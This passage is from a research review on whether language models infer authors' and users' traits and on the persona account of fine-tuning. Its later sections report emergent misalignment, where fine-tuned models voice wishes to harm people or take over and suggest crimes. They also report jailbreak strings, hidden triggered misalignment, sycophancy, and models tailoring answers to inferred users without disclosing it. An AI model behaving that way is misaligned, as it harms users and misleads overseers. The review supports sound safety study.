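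They also mention a simpler possibility. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could learn to give it without representing any persona. The last column gives this some support, because training on true answers raised the score on the other misconceptions by only five percentage points, well within the margin of error of about ten. But training on false answers had a clear effect there too, so learning to answer "no" is probably not the whole explanation.

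To exclude style, Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented arithmetic. Each operation had a true and a false interpretation, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with a token that named its author. In one version of the data, some authors nearly always used the true interpretations and others nearly always used the false ones. The researchers then tested the model on authors whose equations it had seen for three operations but not for a fourth. The model used the true interpretation of the fourth operation for authors who had been reliable on the other three, and the false interpretation for those who had been unreliable.

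This pattern disappeared when the authors in the data did not fall into reliable and unreliable groups. The model predicted that the most reliable new author would be wrong about the fourth operation, because the most similar author in training was wrong about it. The model had learned which authors resemble each other. "True" was the experimenters' name for one of the two groups, and the results would presumably have been much the same with the names swapped.

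Probes could read both the true answer (92 to 100%) and the false one (79 to 96%) from the activations just before the model answered, but did much worse on the answer to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then picks the one that fits the author. However, a token named the author, so the model did not have to infer who was writing. In Andreas's encyclopaedia, the network had to infer the author but not predict anything new about them. The theory requires a model to do both, and neither experiment combines the two steps.

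### False sentences in the same style

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a model trained on ordinary text. They first checked whether false statements cluster in real text as they did in their artificial data, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event took place. Pairs of events that did not take place appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This only indirectly supports the idea that false statements cluster, since an article can correctly report that a meeting did not take place.

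They then gave Llama 3 8B sentences about which languages people speak. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct language in the next sentence was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. They also added a difference-of-means direction for truth at one of the middle layers, which tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

All the sentences had the same form and topic, so neither tone nor topic can easily explain the drop. The model must somehow have compared the earlier sentences with what it had learned about those people, and then treated the text as less reliable. This is good evidence for a modest form of C1 and C2, in which models infer how reliable a text is and adjust their predictions. It does not show whether the model represents a writer who is mistaken, lying or making up a story, although these three writers would have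 different beliefs and desires.

### Weighing the evidence

The formula for averaging over authors also predicts how much each new piece of evidence should shift the weights. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this prediction on the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant had answered as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Then they measured how likely the model was to give that persona's answer to a new question. The persona's answer was "yes" for only half of the questions, so always answering "yes" would not have helped.

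They also steered the model along a direction for the persona, with strength m. In their account, examples are evidence about who is speaking, while steering changes how probable that persona was to begin with. If so, the two effects should add up in the logarithm of the odds:

log [P(persona) / (1 − P(persona))] = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b reflects how probable the persona is without any examples or steering, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. In the encyclopaedia, the corresponding formula is k·log 2, because each statement from A doubles the odds that the author is A-type rather than O-type. Real models gain less from each further example, so the exponent on N is below 1.

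Because the formula describes odds, the probability should follow an S-shaped curve as examples are added, changing little at first, then a lot, then little again. At steering strengths the researchers had left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities correlated almost perfectly with the model's (r = 0.98, averaged over five personas). The formula also predicted how many examples it took to make the persona's answer the more probable one. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results, but steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini.

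Many kinds of gradual learning would produce the S-shaped curve, so the way the two effects combine is more informative. It suggests that examples and steering act on the same quantity, as we would expect if C1 and C2 are about a single representation. But that quantity does not have to represent a person, because the same formula worked for a task without any persona, in which the researchers had swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's average behaviour, so it describes how the model weighs evidence for one pattern, such as a persona, over another.

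### What the model as a whole believes

Even if both claims are right, a model need not have beliefs of its own. The encyclopaedia network can write one article as an A-type author and the next as a B-type author without a settled view on which is right. Andreas similarly argues that we should not expect a language model trained on text by people who disagree to have, as a whole, a belief about any given statement, because the beliefs belong to the authors it simulates in a particular context. This view fits Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, in which a probe for factual answers reversed along with the model's role.

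Training on conflicting sources does not necessarily make a model favour the true ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on texts that solve the same mathematical problems both correctly and incorrectly. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters slightly favoured the correct solutions, giving them 59% of the probability (50% would mean no preference). When the errors followed a coherent false rule, models of every size gave the correct solutions only 43.5 to 48.8%, falling below 50% because of differences in length. A consistent false rule is as easy to predict as a true one, much as a consistent B-type author is as easy to predict as an A-type one.

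Andreas's argument is weaker for statements on which nearly all authors agree. If every author places Paris in France, averaging over them gives the same answer, which looks much like a belief of the model's own. Post-training may also affect the argument, because it trains the model to write as one particular character, the assistant.

Andreas was careful about how much the evidence shows. The experiments found narrow slices of beliefs, desires and intentions that were useful for specific tasks, and all of those on real text were in English. Models also produced text that no coherent author would write. In one sample, GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she had always made it for them when they were a child. Andreas gives several possible reasons for such failures:

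- A person's beliefs and aims are too many to fit into the few thousand tokens that models could process at the time, though later models can process far more.
- Working out how someone would pursue a goal may require a long search through possible plans, while a network does a fixed amount of computation for each token.
- Training text hardly ever comes with labels for what its authors believed and wanted, and models that have to infer hidden variables without labels often settle on the wrong ones.

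The last problem would remain even with a much larger model. The seller of a miracle cure and a sincere believer in it may write exactly the same advertisement, and even a perfect predictor could not tell from the text alone which of them wrote it. Andreas suggests that even a small number of documents labelled with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. Such labels would also improve tests, because researchers could compare what a model represents about an author with what that author thought.

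## Politicians, online writers and chatbot users

Labels of this kind already exist for some real people. Politicians have voting records, members of debating websites often state their party, and chatbot users can tell researchers their age. Most of these labels describe broad traits rather than particular beliefs, but a person's politics is a fair guide to much of what they believe.

### Members of Congress

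*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) looks for representations of political outlook in three small open models with post-training. Its data cover the 552 people who served in the US Congress or as president from 2019 to 2021. Political scientists score each of them from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) by comparing voting records, so people who usually vote together get similar scores.

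The prompt named a lawmaker, asked for a statement by them and began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers then recorded the output of every attention head (Llama 2 7B has 1,024). They fitted a linear probe to each head's output for half of the lawmakers and tested it on the other half. They scored the probes by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and true orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

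Next, the researchers applied the same probes, without refitting them, to prompts about 400 news outlets that panels of analysts had rated from left to right. They also added the probes' directions to the activations while the models wrote short statements on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement, and on a sample of 21 its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The last row of the table shows the correlation between the strength of the edit, from left to right, and the slant of the statements.

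| | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers, best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Lawmakers, average of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| News outlets, same 32 heads | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Edits and slant of the text | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

When the researchers shuffled the lawmakers' scores, the best heads reached only about 0.15. Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones.

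The edits could reverse a position. Unedited, Llama 2 wrote that people should have the right to marry the person they love, but after a strong push to the political right, it wrote that marriage should be between a man and a woman. The edits also worked for a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike (correlations of 0.48 and 0.47). Both came after Llama 2's training data ended, so the model cannot have memorised opinions about them. It wrote in favour of the law whether it was pushed left or right, but gave different reasons. When pushed left, it mentioned communities harmed by environmental damage, and when pushed right, it mentioned dependence on Russia and China.

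Heads in the last third of Llama 2 also predicted the lawmakers' scores, but editing those heads had almost no effect on the text (−0.02, compared with 0.54 for the earlier layers). Here again, probes found information that the model does not seem to use, at least not at that point.

### What party and name give away

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how little a correlation of 0.85 requires. Suppose that a share p of the lawmakers are Republicans and that every Republican's score is to the right of every Democrat's. Recent Congresses come close to this, with p near one half. If a probe detects only party and gives all members of a party the same score, its rank correlation is

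ρ = √(3p(1 − p)),

which is 0.87 for p = ½. A real probe's predictions would also vary within each party, and if they did so at random, the correlation would be 0.75. The best heads' scores lie between these two values, so most of what the probes detect may be party membership. Shuffling the scores doesn't address this, because it breaks the link with party too. Correlations within each party would show whether the probes can tell moderates from hardliners.

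The result on news outlets is better evidence for a general left-right scale, since outlets do not belong to a party. But a model can learn from its training text which party an outlet tends to favour.

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis at Brown University, repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and two newer models and added a useful control. The models received the same politicians' names, but the task was to reverse the letters of the name. The table shows the best head's correlation in each condition, including one for members of the European Parliament:

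| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, statement by the politician | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, letters of the name reversed | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, statement by the politician | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Most of the correlation therefore remains when the task has nothing to do with politics. In this respect, the experiment resembles the one on cities, where the model had stored facts about the places named in the prompts. The prompts contained nothing the politician had written, so the probes show that models associate a named person with a political outlook, but not that they can infer a writer's outlook from a text. The edits also show that this outlook affects what the models write.

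The European scores come from votes between 1999 and 2004 and use a similar method. The best heads reached correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 for US Congresses of the same years, so the age of the votes does not explain the lower European correlations. The models may have seen less text about European members, especially in English. The difference may also arise because no single label divides the European Parliament into a left and a right half, as party does in Congress. Still, mostly the same heads did well for both legislatures. The heads' rankings for the two legislatures correlated at 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either legislature and the letter-reversing task. Nourji did not edit any activations, so it is unknown whether the models use the European information.

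Kim and colleagues had also found that their American probes worked better in some foreign countries than in others. For 411 political parties outside the United States, the correlation was 0.53. It was 0.92 in New Zealand and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some other countries.

A direction that works for one political task may not work for another. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered a model along directions for lawmakers' scores while it detected political bias, simulated voters' preferences and rewrote slanted text. The directions transferred well to detecting bias but less well to simulating voters. Zhang concludes that models represent ideology in several partly separate ways. If so, a probe for how lawmakers vote may be a poor guide to what a model would predict about an ordinary voter.

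### Writers without names

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B infers politicians' party from what they write. Tam ran the model on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, one at a time and without the author's name, which could have revealed the party. When the prompt asked for the author's party, the model was right 64.4% of the time. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the tweet had an AUC of up to 0.945. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one, so guessing gives 0.5.

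Tam notes that the two figures are on different scales, but a rough comparison is possible. At the layer Tam studied most closely, the average scores of the two parties' tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off classifies about 83% of tweets correctly. The activations therefore seem to contain considerably more information about party than the model's answers show.

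However, the probe was trained on many labelled tweets, while the model answered without seeing any. The probe could have learned which topics and slogans each party favoured in those years. A word-count classifier trained on the same labels would be a suitable baseline. The probe's score of 0.53 in the earliest layer can't serve as that baseline, because the activations there contain little besides the tweet's last token.

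Tam also steered the model along the probe's direction while it continued 150 openings, most of them on contested issues. After "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the model cited a study by the Economic Policy Institute about higher earnings when steered left, and one by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about costs to families when steered right. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians and commentators, often from the side it was steered toward. The direction evidently carries information about who tends to say what, as well as about tone.

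Some results did not fit the expected pattern. When pushed to the right, the model continued "Repealing Obamacare would" with medical charities' objections to repeal. Some continuations still had a clear slant after the direction was removed. Pushing the model left or right hardly changed its advice about cars and home energy.

Tam's experiments show that steering a model along a direction that separates writers by party also changes which kind of writer the model sounds like. This is close to Andreas's second claim, that representations of an author influence the text a model generates. Tam also concludes that models fit their answers to the politics they infer in their users, but the experiments do not test this, because the tweets came from politicians and the steered prompts contained no information about a user.

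Members of Congress write about politics for a living, which makes their party easy to guess. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, a paper from March 2026, used posts by ordinary people on all sorts of topics. On the website Debate.org, 3,511 people had stated that they were Republicans or Democrats. On Reddit, the researchers selected about 2,000 people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They then asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to guess each person's side and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The table shows F1 scores:

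| | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best conventional classifier, single texts | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single texts | 0.619 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o, single texts | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o, whole person, non-political topics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o, whole person, politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On single texts, GPT-4o did only slightly better than a conventional classifier trained on labelled examples, and Llama did worse than such a classifier on Reddit texts. But the LLMs were given no labelled examples for this task, so they must have learned the relevant associations in their general training.

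The scores for whole people combine the model's most confident guesses. The large improvement suggests that each text is weak evidence and that the model's confidence is a fairly good guide to which texts are informative. Posts about religion on Debate.org were nearly as revealing as posts about politics (0.742 compared with 0.750), while posts about sport, music and fashion revealed much less. The results held up when the researchers used a stricter filter for political content. The model was more confident about texts that contained obviously political words, such as "abortion", or names with political associations, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

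The guesses were accurate, but Lee and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so the study provides no evidence of an internal representation. It also does not show that a model makes such guesses when nobody asks for them.

### Role-played users

Good advice about clothes or travel depends on who wants it, so a chatbot can give better advice if it infers things about the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked for such inferences in the chat version of Llama 2 13B. The researchers found no suitable set of real conversations with information about the users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations. Each prompt specified one trait of the imaginary user, such as being male, and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

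They fitted two kinds of linear probe. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activations at its end. For the "control" probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message, with no added sentence.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, pushing the model towards one value for the first and a contrasting value for the second. GPT-4 then judged which answer belonged to which value, where guessing would be right half the time.

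Garg later calculated a floor for the same traits from the wording of the conversations:

| | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe | Successful edits (control probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Gender (two) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 93% |
| Education (three levels) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status (three levels) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 97% |

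The probes are accurate, but the reading probes are all within the margin of error of the predictor that uses only the wording (first column), and the control probes all score below it. The probes had little room to do better, because the role-played users revealed their traits in what they wrote. Some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg fitted the wording predictor on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 for the three traits where this test was possible.

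Garg points out that this does not rule out a model of the user, but means that the accuracies are not evidence for one. The edits are better evidence because the questions stayed the same while the answers changed in more than vocabulary. For example, when someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After an edit towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

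Chen and colleagues also had 19 real people talk to the model about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the reading probes were right about their age group, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The participants were too similar for this to show that the probes can tell one real user from another. All of them had a degree, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women, so always answering "an adult woman with a degree" would have been right at least 82% of the time. The probes must still have picked up something, because they were not fitted to this group and blind guessing would have been right only about 36% of the time.

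When a man asked for advice on an outfit, the model suggested dresses, and the probe gave his gender as female. The probe's answer was wrong, but it matched how the model was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases.

### What a model answers about its user

That error raises the question of whether a probe for a user's traits should predict who the user is or who the model infers the user to be. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) uses the model's inference as the correct label. If the user is a Brazilian woman and the model answers that it is talking to a European man, the correct label is "European man".

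They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B on about 58,000 texts. Nearly half were real conversations with chatbots, and the rest were prompts that other researchers had collected to test models' safety. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 traits such as income, education and trust in AI. Record the probabilities of the answers, and average them over several wordings and orders of the options.
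2. Run the model on the conversation alone. Take the activations h at the last token and compress them into a vector of 128 numbers, v = Ah.
3. Give a second copy of the model only the question, without the conversation, and add the vector to its activations, h′ = h_q + Bv, where h_q are the copy's own activations.
4. Adjust A and B, but not the model, until the copy's answers match those from the first step as closely as possible.

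The copy never receives the conversation, so all its information about the user comes from the 128 numbers. The order of the options changes between versions of a question, so the vector cannot succeed by making the letter A more probable.

For each trait, the researchers then subtracted the average vector for users with one value from the average for users with another and added the difference to the model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of the answers about that trait. Ordinary steering, which uses the same kind of difference between uncompressed activations, changed 21%, and random vectors of the same size changed 13%. In the other two models, the method beat ordinary steering by only 23 and 13 percentage points.

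The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it was trained to change answers to the same kind of multiple-choice question used in the test, whereas ordinary steering had no such training. The 78% therefore shows that a small vector can carry enough information to change the model's answers about its user, but not that other behaviour would change as often. Holmov and colleagues give some examples of other behaviour changing, in which the edit altered the protagonist of a story or the choice of a film. They also found, as other studies have, that the intentions a model infers in its user can affect whether it refuses a request.

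The edits were also not very precise. When the researchers changed one trait in Llama 3.1 8B, 37% of the answers about the other 12 traits changed too. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since raising a user's inferred income should perhaps also affect the answer about their education. But they make it hard to say that the vector contains a separate entry for each trait.

The three models represented users in partly compatible ways. Holmov and colleagues fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to another's and used it to transfer users from the first model to the second. Where the two models gave different answers about a user, the second model's answer changed to match the first's in 53 to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. The models also shared a default user, as the average vector in each corresponded to a male, European, middle-income user with no strong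 politics. The researchers think this probably reflects the conversations they used.

### Stated and unstated traits

Holmov and colleagues' most important result for the earlier studies is that probes fitted on artificial prompts worked poorly on natural texts. As several previous studies had done, they put an explicit clue about the user in front of an unrelated task and fitted probes on the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind, but only 0.43 when they had to predict the model's answers about users in the natural texts. In the other two models, the score fell from 0.98 to about 0.40. Across the three models, probes fitted on the natural texts scored 0.70 to 0.72 on new texts of that kind and 0.58 to 0.72 on the artificial prompts.

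Part of the drop may come from the labels, which were presumably the stated traits in the artificial prompts but the model's own answers in the natural ones. Even so, a probe that works nearly perfectly when users state their traits evidently may not work when the model has to infer them. The same concern applies to the role-played users, who were told to make their traits show.

Because the researchers took the activations before asking any question, the scores of 0.70 to 0.72 on natural texts also suggest that some of the information behind the model's answers was already present at the end of the conversation. Studies that only ask a model to guess, like the one by Lee and colleagues, cannot settle this. But as with Chen and colleagues' probes, we would need to know how well the wording alone predicts the model's answers to judge how much the activations add.

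### Flattery and worse answers

Behavioural evidence that models adapt to their users predates all of these probes. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that models tended to agree with views the user had stated, behaviour now called sycophancy. They also found that models gave worse answers to users who seemed less educated, the effect Bowman mentions.

Agreeing with a stated view requires little inference, because the view is in the prompt. A model might also have simply learned that people who talk to each other tend to agree. To give less educated users worse answers, a model has to detect signs of the user's education and connect them with mistakes. But errors often occur together in text, so the model may only be predicting a conversation in which both sides are less reliable.

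Researchers could test these explanations by putting the same opinions and spelling mistakes in a message that the user quotes from a neighbour. The quoted message should have little effect on the model's answers if the model adapts to its user, but about as much effect as the user's own words if the model only continues the general character of the text. To test whether a model infers beliefs that nobody has stated, researchers could have the user give a view on gun control and then ask about climate policy.

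Newer observations suggest that the problem persisted in models after 2022. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study could change the traits and compare the answers. One noticed that the answer became much shorter after they changed the user's education or status. Another asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after setting the status to low. Three found that answers were more detailed when they set the gender to male. These reports are anecdotal, and the participants knew which trait they had changed.

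Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study of more recent models by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce. The study found that frontier models change their behaviour according to who the user seems to be, but rarely mention this. A model's written output may therefore reveal little about what it has inferred about its user.

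## What training examples imply about their author

A model makes inferences about politicians, online writers and users while it processes a text, without changing its weights. Training does change the weights, and the same sentence might change them differently depending on who seems to have written it. A model trained on a doctor's wrong answer might learn a false fact about medicine, that the doctor is careless, or that the doctor wants to harm patients. Several experiments test whether a model trained on a few thousand answers starts to write like the kind of person who would have given them.

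### Marks of reliability

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn which sources to learn from. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with a random alias. Separate training texts, called definitions, stated which alias stood for which person. Each definition began with one of two tags. The tags were random strings of six characters, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand. The training had two stages:

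1. The model learned from definitions and questions together. Definitions with the reliable tag fitted the answers. For example, "xyz" was Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted. "Abc" was supposedly Socrates, but the answers about "abc" were false of Socrates.
2. The model learned from definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. All of these definitions were correct, and the training data contained no questions about the new aliases.

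When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 repetitions. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. The first stage must therefore have changed how much the model learned from a text with a given tag.

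In another version, the tags were not always right. The model ignored them when they were right 50% of the time. When they were right 95% of the time, it relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true ones with the unreliable tag.

It is doubtful that the model represented the tags as sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that it may have just learned that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model also did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. The basic effect even appeared in a network that classified images of digits. Networks can evidently learn which marks go with useful examples, and then learn more from examples with those marks, without representing an author.

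### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a much broader effect, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards, the model's answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment with four models and used secure code as a control. They asked each model eight open questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned:

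| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so part of their drop comes from fine-tuning on any code. Insecure code lowered the scores much further.

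Wrong advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice did not have this effect. When correct and incorrect data were mixed, the effect appeared with 25% of the health answers wrong, whereas code required 75%.

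GPT-4o had written these wrong answers on instruction before the fine-tuning, so they might have carried traces of that instruction. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which o3-mini wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded the incorrect ones. o3-mini still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to playing another character, such as a "bad boy".

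The effect can also depend on superficial properties of the data. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly fast recovery in other models, but attributes most of it to differences in answer length.

### When the user asks for insecure code

Marks, Lindsey and Olah report in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Harmful content in the answers is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment. Someone who adds a security hole unasked may be malicious, but someone who adds one on request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

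A less interesting explanation is that an instruction-following model probably already gives insecure code a fairly high probability when the user asks for it, so the training has less to change. Comparing training runs that changed the model's weights by the same amount could test this. The model may also have learned to behave badly only in certain contexts. In 2026, Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment until something in the prompt triggers it.

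### Old bird names and a German-speaking assistant

Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were in the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names are harmless, so this result cannot come from weakened safety training or a general tendency towards harmful answers.

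However, old bird names and old facts appear in the same books, so the model may have inferred a document's period without representing a person who lived then. Similarly, the network trained on Andreas's invented encyclopaedia may have inferred a topic instead of a belief.

A third experiment is more clearly about a character. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although no training example showed Pangolin doing so. The model had connected a trait with a named character and used that trait when playing the character.

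### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain all of these results with one theory. A base model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from its training text. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose answers users receive. When developers train the model to give answer y to prompt x, the theory asks what sort of character would say that, and predicts that the Assistant will become more like this character. With c for a type of character,

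P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c).

This is the same rule as for inferring the author of a document, but the result now stays in the weights and affects unrelated conversations. If a malicious programmer is twice as likely as an honest one to give a certain insecure answer, ten independent answers of this kind multiply the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both programmers are equally likely to provide it, so the odds stay the same however many examples there are. Marks and colleagues consider the strictest version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only reweights characters, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

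The calculation leaves out careless programmers, who presumably write most insecure code. If the training had made GPT-4o incompetent but friendly, the theory could have explained that just as easily. A defender can reply that a careless programmer would get some answers right, whereas every answer in the data had a security hole. That is plausible, but it explains the result after the fact. A harder test would be to predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset before training it.

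There is also evidence that the Assistant draws on characters from the original training text. In 2026, Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a base model's training text, and the resulting assistant behaved worse. Adding descriptions of well-behaved systems made the assistant behave better.

### The "toxic persona"

To find out what fine-tuning had changed in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder on some of the text from GPT-4o's original training and then

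1. measured how active each feature was on 44 questions, before and after the fine-tuning;
2. selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most;
3. steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that affected misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. When the researchers added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations, the model answered like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment. The researchers limited the strength of these edits so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

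The feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison. It increased even when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the model still gave no misaligned answers in the tests.

Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, and they have different effects. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, whereas one of the satire features did reduce it. Different training data activated different combinations of features. If these features represent characters, fine-tuning seems to produce a mixture of several.

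In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A feature that seems to represent villains may only represent how they speak, much as the sentiment unit in the network trained on Amazon reviews may have tracked tone. The method also favours the theory, because Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text from before the fine-tuning, so it was unlikely to find a feature that the fine-tuning had created. Marks and colleagues make a similar point about interpretability research in general. If representations from the original training are easier to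 interpret than new ones, researchers will find a disproportionate number of the original ones, and the evidence for the theory will look stronger than it is.

### Behaviour that fits no character

Marks and colleagues list several observations that seem to conflict with their theory:

- Models make mistakes that people seldom make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.
- Models contradict themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect and then apologised.
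- Meaningless strings of text can make some models comply with harmful requests, though no character would plausibly find them persuasive.

One explanation for a model's strange answers is that the network has a limited ability to simulate the Assistant. Similarly, an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will give this error even to a brilliant scientist in a story. This is a reasonable explanation for arithmetic mistakes. But if every strange answer can count as a badly simulated character, little could refute the theory that the network is simulating one.

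Two further findings count against the view that an assistant is still purely a predictor of text. First, some features exist only after post-training, although they made up less than 1% of the features in one study. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, a probability question about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. It produced the result that led to the dice question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while the base model usually gave both about the same probability. The assistant's preferences affected the user's words, which the Assistant does not write. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, but they do not rule out that the network has acquired preferences of its own.

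### Explanations without a character

Emergent misalignment might arise without a character, if training on harmful answers in one field strengthens something the model uses for harmful answers in every field. Anna Soligo and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each model, they found a direction in its activations that could be used to increase or reduce misalignment. The directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

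Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for shared weights instead. They estimated how much each weight contributed to misaligned answers and to ordinary tasks, then set to zero the few that mattered only for misaligned answers. When they did this before fine-tuning, the model still learned the narrow behaviour but showed less misalignment elsewhere. In most cases, zeroing weights identified with one kind of training data also reduced the effect of another kind.

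A model would also need shared directions and weights to play a villain in many contexts, so neither result rules out the possibility that the model is playing a character. A mechanism that only produces harmful answers also cannot explain the bird-name result.

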